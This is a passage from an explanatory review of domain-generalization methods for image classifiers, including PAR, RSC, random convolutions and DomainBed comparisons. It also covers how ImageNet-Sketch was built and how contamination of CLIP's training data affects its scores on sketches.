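| PAR_H | 66.3% | 68.3% | 89.6% | 64.1% | 72.1% |
| MetaReg | 69.8% | 70.4% | 91.1% | 59.2% | 72.6% |

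PAR's most striking result is its 8.6-point gain on sketches. Wang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only domain without colour, so a network that has learned to use colour, usually a local cue, cannot use it there.

The comparison with AlexNet is less reliable than it appears in the table, because the table's AlexNet scores come from Li and colleagues' 2017 paper rather than a new run. PAR's average is 4.3 points higher than AlexNet's in the table, but the text of the PAR paper gives the improvement as 2%, possibly because the researchers' own AlexNet did better than the published one.

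A second set of results supports this suspicion. Wang and colleagues also trained PAR under the conditions used for JiGen, a method that makes a network solve jigsaw puzzles of image patches. These conditions included a different split of the data and extra augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images such as turning some grey. PAR then averaged 73.1%, PAR_H 73.5% and JiGen 73.4%. The PAR paper gives no score for plain AlexNet in this setting, but *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 71.5%, taken from the JiGen paper. That is slightly above PAR's score without the augmentation. Against this baseline, PAR's gain shrinks to 1.5 points on average and 1.8 on sketches, though PAR_H still leads by 4.6 points on sketches. Some benefit remains, but the training conditions account for much of the original difference.

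### The reviewers' objections

A NeurIPS reviewer found the main argument of Wang and colleagues' paper counter-intuitive, because a patch showing a face may be enough to classify an image as a person. Their answer in the paper is that local patterns can predict the label well in the training data but may be less reliable elsewhere than larger-scale ones. They also warn that PAR may not improve accuracy on familiar kinds of images, and can reduce it, when local patterns do indicate the class.

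The answer deals with patterns that happen to accompany a class, but a face is part of what makes something a picture of a person. The example poses little problem for basic PAR in practice, since a first-layer patch in AlexNet is only 11 pixels wide and would rarely contain a face. The objection is stronger for classes defined by local patterns. In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five collections of aerial and satellite photographs, and smoothing away texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five. They suggest that texture-like patterns define many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas. Penalizing local patterns there would remove evidence that the network should use.

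Another reviewer asked how a user should choose among four versions of PAR when a different one did best on each dataset. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing according to one's understanding of the problem, and note that no variant consistently beats the basic method. This advice gives little help to a user who does not know how the new images will differ. The same reviewer doubted that the network had discarded colour and texture, and asked for the patch classifier's accuracy. The published appendix shows that it fell only from 20% to 15%, which partly supports the reviewer's doubt.

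The reviewer also wanted comparisons with three recent methods. After the discussion, the reviewer leaned towards acceptance but was still dissatisfied with the comparisons. Of the three methods, the final paper includes only JiGen. The other two, Feature-Critic and Epi-FCR, had published PACS averages of 70.4% and 72.0% with AlexNet, so PAR would have fallen between them.

### How large is a local cue?

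The cue-removal experiment by Burgert and colleagues affects PAR differently from HEX. It weakens the case against texture, but it supports the broader claim that networks depend more on local cues than on the arrangement of the whole object, because the standard ResNet-50 coped with shuffled 75-pixel tiles and failed with 37-pixel ones.

PAR may still penalize the wrong cues. Shuffling 37-pixel tiles leaves most 11-pixel patches intact, so a network that relied mainly on patches of that size should have kept most of its accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the cues that matter most are much larger than the patches the basic method acts on. However, Burgert and colleagues did not test PAR or AlexNet, and the hard edges between shuffled tiles may have caused some of the loss.

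PAR_H may come closer, because in the standard AlexNet design a response in the second convolutional layer depends on a patch about 51 pixels wide, which is between the two tile sizes. PAR_H was also the best version on PACS, especially on sketches. Its failure on CIFAR-10 does not rule out this explanation, because those images are only 32 pixels wide and a larger patch soon covers most of the object. A direct test would vary the patch size on full-sized photographs and keep everything else fixed.

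### Muting the dominant features

Haohan Wang and Eric Xing continued this line of work in 2020 with Zeyi Huang and Dong Huang. Their method, representation self-challenging (RSC), assumes that a network stops learning new features once it has enough to fit the training data. Huang and colleagues compare such a network to a child who learns from a picture book that cats have chubby faces and never notices the ears. Unlike the earlier work, RSC does not assume that local cues are unreliable.

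RSC repeats three steps during training:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each feature, which measures how much a small increase in that feature would raise the score.
2. Set the features with the largest gradients to zero.
3. Predict the label from what remains, and update the whole network using the resulting error.

Suppose the features for a cat's face, ears and body have values (4, 1, 2) and gradients (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). Muting the third of the features with the largest gradients gives (0, 1, 2), so the network has to get better at recognizing the cat from its ears and body. After training, RSC mutes nothing, so the network can use the face again. This avoids much of the reviewer's objection to PAR, since the network may use the face as long as it can also recognize the cat without it.

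Huang and colleagues apply RSC to a ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid of positions and 512 channels. One version mutes every feature at the positions with the largest average gradients, and another mutes whole channels. Using both worked best, raising average accuracy on PACS from 79.9% to 85.2%. Muting features at random reached only 81.2%, and muting the most active ones reached 82.9%, so choosing by gradient accounted for most of the gain.

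With AlexNet, RSC averaged 76.1%, ahead of the earlier methods PAR_H (72.1%) and HEX (70.2%), although the training conditions differed. With a ResNet-50, it averaged 87.8%, against 83.3% for ordinary training, and scored 83.4% on sketches, against 70.6%. RSC also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.1% to 77.2%, whereas PAR came with a warning about accuracy on familiar images. But the RSC networks had 80 epochs of extra fine-tuning, and the baseline was the standard published model.

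The choice of settings is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues compared muting different shares of the features and found that muting one third worked best. They made that comparison on the PACS test domains and then reported accuracy on the same domains. In real use, nobody would have labelled images from the unfamiliar domain to help choose the settings.

### Against well-tuned ordinary training

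In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built a test suite called DomainBed to compare such methods on equal terms. It had seven datasets and fourteen training methods, including empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on all the source domains pooled together. Every method used the same augmentation and, on five of the datasets, started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

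They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-back images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and measures accuracy on it. The third, which they call an oracle, uses images from the test domain, and they do not consider it a valid way to evaluate a method. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the other methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, and SagNet randomizes an image's style while keeping its content.

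| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | RSC | DANN | SagNet | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training images | 66.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| One training domain left out | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.7% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |

RSC was half a point below ordinary training under every rule. On PACS, with the first rule, it scored 85.2% against 85.5%, so its published lead of 4.5 points disappeared. RSC scored 2.6 points lower than in its own paper, and ordinary training scored 2.2 points higher. On sketches alone, ordinary training reached 79.3%, up from 70.6% in the RSC paper.

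Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules, but their table shows CORAL ahead by 1.8 points under the second rule. They found none of the improvements statistically significant. SagNet, the tested method closest in aim to HEX and PAR, was never more than 0.6 points ahead of ERM.

The DomainBed study did not test HEX or PAR. It includes HEX only in a list of published results and does not mention PAR. On rotated digits, ERM scored 98.0%, 2.2 points above HEX's published average, but ERM was trained on all of MNIST and HEX on only 1,000 digits. Such comparisons are weak evidence about HEX itself, because the networks and data were different. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 was enough to raise accuracy by 3.7 points in the DomainBed study.

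Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that a negative result holds only for the conditions tested, and that a better implementation might beat ERM. They also note that most of the methods can imitate ordinary training if their settings make the penalty negligible, which helps explain why the scores are so close. PAR can do this too. They mainly recommend that every method come with a rule for choosing its settings. PAR has no such rule for λ or for the choice of variant. They also question the benchmarks, since the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect some labelled cartoons.

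Comparisons from 2026 mostly agree. *PAPT++* (2026) reports a test of a ResNet-18 under five levels of distribution shift, in which RSC averaged 69.1% and ordinary training 68.9%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four DomainBed datasets. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training reached 59.8%, ahead of DANN at 52.2% and CORAL at 58.1%. The newer method SAGM did better, at 61.9%, but ordinary training matched that figure when a small vision transformer replaced the ResNet-50.

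Results also depend on how much of the network a method can change. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that beat recent competitors by more than two points on PACS when the pretrained layers stayed fixed. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on photos, the method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that information about the test domain can still leak into DomainBed's results. It recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels and testing each trained model on several unfamiliar domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in the standard benchmarks are not well separated and that CLIP already does well on them without further training, possibly because it saw similar images during pretraining.

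## ImageNet-Sketch: how it was made and what its scores show

PACS has only seven classes, so success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on a larger task. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using pictures with no colour and little texture.

### Collecting the sketches

Wang, Lipton and their coauthors searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and restricted the results to black-and-white pictures. They collected 100 images per class, then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 remained in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies.

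The PAR paper reports that ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images, 50 per class, the same as ImageNet's validation set. The version in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has 50,889 images, so some classes must have more than 50.

Earlier sketch collections had fewer classes than ImageNet, with 125 in Sketchy and 345 in Quick, Draw!. Because ImageNet-Sketch has the same classes as ImageNet, researchers can test an ImageNet network on it without matching up labels or retraining the final layer. Other researchers had made harder versions of ImageNet by altering its photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did by repainting them. An altered photograph keeps the original pose and composition, whereas a separately collected drawing can differ in both. ImageNet-Sketch is therefore a broader test but a less controlled one. A network may fail on a sketch because the sketch lacks texture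 or colour, shows an unusual pose, or is badly drawn, and the score does not separate these causes.

The collection method also has weaknesses. The set includes flipped copies, so some drawings count twice, and the PAR paper does not give the number of copies. Searching by name is unreliable when classes share a name, as with ImageNet's two "crane" classes, one for the bird and one for the machine. ImageNet also has separate classes for the red fox and the grey fox, which are hard to tell apart without colour. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the sketches, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch* warns that some images may be under copyright.

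### The first scores

Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet for five more epochs with PAR, using only ImageNet photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five guesses is right.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.04% | 24.80% |
| HEX | 12.92% | 26.54% |
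| PAR | 13.06% | 26.27% |
| DANN, with access to unlabelled sketches | 13.60% | 27.12% |
| JiGen, with extra augmentation | 14.69% | 28.98% |
| PAR, with extra augmentation | 14.94% | 29.49% |

PAR scored one point higher than AlexNet and only 0.14 points higher than HEX, which had the better top-5 score. The extra augmentation raised PAR's accuracy by 1.88 points, nearly twice PAR's gain over AlexNet. The comparison does not include an AlexNet with that augmentation, or one with five more epochs of ordinary training, so the one-point gain may not come entirely from the penalty.

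AlexNet and PAR both classified the same 5,025 sketches correctly. AlexNet alone was right on another 1,098, and PAR alone on another 1,617. The totals, 6,123 and 6,642, fit the published percentages much better if the test set had 50,889 images than if it had 50,000. With so many sketches, PAR's lead of 519 is too large to be due to chance in which images Google returned. It could still be due to chance in training, since the table has only one score for each method.

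Wang and colleagues looked for signs that PAR had changed what the network relied on. AlexNet labelled an Afghan hound as a mop, presumably because of the fur, and a stethoscope as a hook. PAR got both right, but it labelled three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, as crossword puzzles. The hound error fits the idea that AlexNet depends on texture, whereas mistaking a stethoscope's curve for a hook is an error about local shape. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and their explanations are guesses.

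### Random convolutions and other training methods

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, changed the training images instead of penalizing the network. They passed a photograph through a single convolutional layer with random weights and used the output as a new training image with the same label. The layer got new weights for the next image, so the distortion kept changing.

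The filters are 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. For a filter k pixels wide, each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the contrast of the output close to that of the original. A filter one pixel wide recolours the image at random. Wider filters also scramble detail smaller than the filter. Since the same filter applies everywhere, patches that looked alike still look alike afterwards, so the outlines of larger shapes survive.

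In the variant that scored highest on ImageNet-Sketch, each image has a 50% chance of staying unaltered. The network classifies three versions of every photograph, and training adds an extra penalty when the three answers differ from their average. This makes changes in texture and colour less likely to affect the answer.

The table separates the network from the training method. All of these networks learned from ImageNet photographs or altered copies of them.

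| Network | Training | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary, by Xu and colleagues | 10.28% |
| AlexNet | Ordinary, in the PAR paper | 12.04% |
| AlexNet | PAR | 13.06% |
| AlexNet | RSC | 16.12% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet repainted in random styles | 17.62% |
| AlexNet | Random convolutions | 18.09% |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothing that preserves edges | 24.49% |
| ResNet-50 | Augmentation that reduces reliance on texture | 30.9% |

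Random convolutions raised accuracy by 7.8 points over Xu's own baseline, which was weaker than the one Wang and colleagues used. Making texture unreliable did help with sketches, which supports the aim of the 2019 papers, but the result suggests that changing the data was a more effective way to do it. The ResNet-50 scores are not evidence that those training methods are better still, because ResNet-50 is a stronger network.

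Networks with a stronger preference for shape did not always recognize sketches better. On the cue-conflict test, random convolutions raised AlexNet's shape score from 25.4% to 48.2%. Blending each distorted image with the original raised it further, to 54.9%, but the network trained this way scored only 16.91% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Xu and colleagues also reran PAR on PACS. In their own implementation, PAR raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 66.7%. Under conditions closer to the PAR paper's, PAR scored 71.1% and plain AlexNet scored 70.2%. The 70.2% score is further evidence that the baseline in the PAR paper was too low. Random convolutions without the extra penalty averaged 70.5% against the 66.6% baseline, with most of the gain on sketches.

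### A test for large pretrained models

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web. It turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the image. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for every class and picks the caption whose list is closest to the image's. CLIP can therefore sort images into the ImageNet classes without training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification.

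ImageNet-Sketch became one of a standard group of tests for such models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses it with three others: ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions in 200 classes; ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs that standard models get wrong; and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. For ImageNet-Sketch, the paper uses captions of the form "This is a sketch of a [class]". These captions identify the image as a sketch, information that HEX and PAR were not given.

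*One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (2025) lists scores of 46.1% for one version of CLIP and 50.2% for the best adaptation method in the same comparison. Newer models score far higher. The next table comes from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Meta's model of that name. Google's CoCa and BASIC are older and were trained on a private collection of images.

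| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 85.7% | 95.7% | 76.1% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP2, largest version | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

These models score within 1.5 points of one another on sketches, and the 2025 models did not beat the 2022 model CoCa. The style of the pictures probably does not cause most of the remaining errors, because the same models correctly classify about 96% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. That test has only 200 classes, so it requires fewer fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. Some errors on ImageNet-Sketch may also come from wrong labels or from classes that look alike in black-and-white drawings.

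Bolya and colleagues tracked the average of six tests, including ImageNet-Sketch, while tuning their training recipe. This resembles the problem with RSC, whose developers chose a setting using the PACS test domains. Any one of Bolya and colleagues' choices probably had a small effect, but the sketches were no longer completely independent of the model's development.

### Removing near-copies from the training data

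A larger problem is that web images include many drawings. ImageNet-Sketch came from a Google search, so some of its pictures may even be in the training data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

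They measured how similar two images are by comparing their CLIP embeddings. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no very similar image in the training data, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there. This doesn't prove that the duplicates caused the better scores, because popular subjects may have more copies online and also be easier to recognize.

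To test the cause, the researchers removed images from a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures, from which they had already taken out repeated images:

1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed about 8 million images. The remaining data were no more similar to any test sketch than ImageNet is, yet accuracy fell only slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not fully explain CLIP's success and that some other property of the data must matter.

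### Removing renditions altogether

The experiment still let the model learn what drawings look like. If the test set contains a sketch of a magpie, removing similar magpies from the training data leaves thousands of sketches of other things. A largely overlapping team addressed this problem a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They call it domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain the style of a test set that is meant to be unfamiliar, even if they contain none of its images.

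One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures that kept fine texture counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set them strictly enough that 98% of the validation images they assigned to a category belonged there. At that setting, at least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 team's pruned data still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million images.

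Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They averaged the results over seven rendition test sets: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and five from DomainNet, a collection of images covering 345 classes in six styles. The last column shows results on cleaned versions of these test sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets | Rendition test sets, cleaned |
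|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The natural-only set also excludes ambiguous pictures, such as photographs with large drawn elements, but their absence does not seem to explain the fall, because adding renditions was enough to restore the score (second row). The pattern was the same for training sets of 4 million images and more, so a larger collection of photographs does not seem to solve the problem.

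The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each training set. If some classes appear more often in renditions than in photographs, part of the gain may come from training on more examples of those classes. This probably wouldn't explain the whole gain, because accuracy on natural images barely changed when 13 million photographs were replaced.

For networks trained only on ImageNet, the sketches are still unfamiliar. When the team removed suspected renditions from ImageNet and retrained ResNet-50 models, the models' scores did not change significantly. The 2019 comparisons between AlexNet, HEX and PAR are therefore still valid tests on an unseen domain. A 77% score from a model trained on billions of web images is evidence that the model recognizes sketches well, but not that it learned to do so from photographs.

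### Photographs among the sketches

The test set is also contaminated with natural images. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch images, Mayilvahanan's team labelled 937 as renditions, 49 as natural and 14 as ambiguous. If the sample is representative, the full set contains about 2,500 natural images. That is nearly five times PAR's lead over AlexNet in correctly classified images.

This matters most for weak models. If AlexNet classified half of those natural images correctly, they would account for a fifth of all its correct answers, and its accuracy on the rest would be about 10%. The natural images make it harder to tell how much either AlexNet or PAR learned about sketches, though they do not necessarily favour AlexNet, since both networks were tested on the same images.

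The team's cleaned version keeps 34,564 images in 991 classes. This is much smaller than expected from the hand-labelled sample, because the strict classifier also rejects many genuine sketches. Across all seven rendition test sets, cleaning widened the gap between the natural-only model and the random-sample model from 19 to 22 points. The natural-only model's scores on the original test sets had therefore been too high as a measure of its performance on renditions.

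### How much other styles help

Removing every rendition is a stricter test than checking whether a model can recognize sketches after seeing paintings and cartoons. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran the less strict version in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus pictures from DomainNet, kept the training set sizes comparable, and tested every model on the same DomainNet sketches.

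| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first and last rows. CLIP can therefore learn something about sketches from clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, though much less than from sketches of the objects it has to recognize.

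Surprisingly, adding sketches made the model in the third row slightly worse. The test sketches showed only some of DomainNet's classes, but the model could answer with any of them. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen sketched, and so chose those too often. To check, they replaced the added sketches in the training data with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out every class that overlaps with DomainNet. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports their explanation.

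Kempf and colleagues use this result to reinterpret the 2023 experiment. After the pruning, LAION still had millions of drawings, including many of objects outside the test set. A model could learn the style from those drawings and the objects from photographs, then combine the two. This would explain why removing close matches did far less harm than removing all renditions. They say further work must rule out other causes. Their own training sets had only about 0.5 to 10 million images.

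The combination does not always work. On Quick, Draw! doodles, one of Kempf and colleagues' models scored 50.7% on classes it had been trained on as doodles and 1.7% on classes it had been trained on only in other styles. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer features with other pictures of the same objects than the other styles did. The researchers think the model processed doodles separately, so what it had learned about an object from photographs or paintings did little to help it recognize a doodle of that object.
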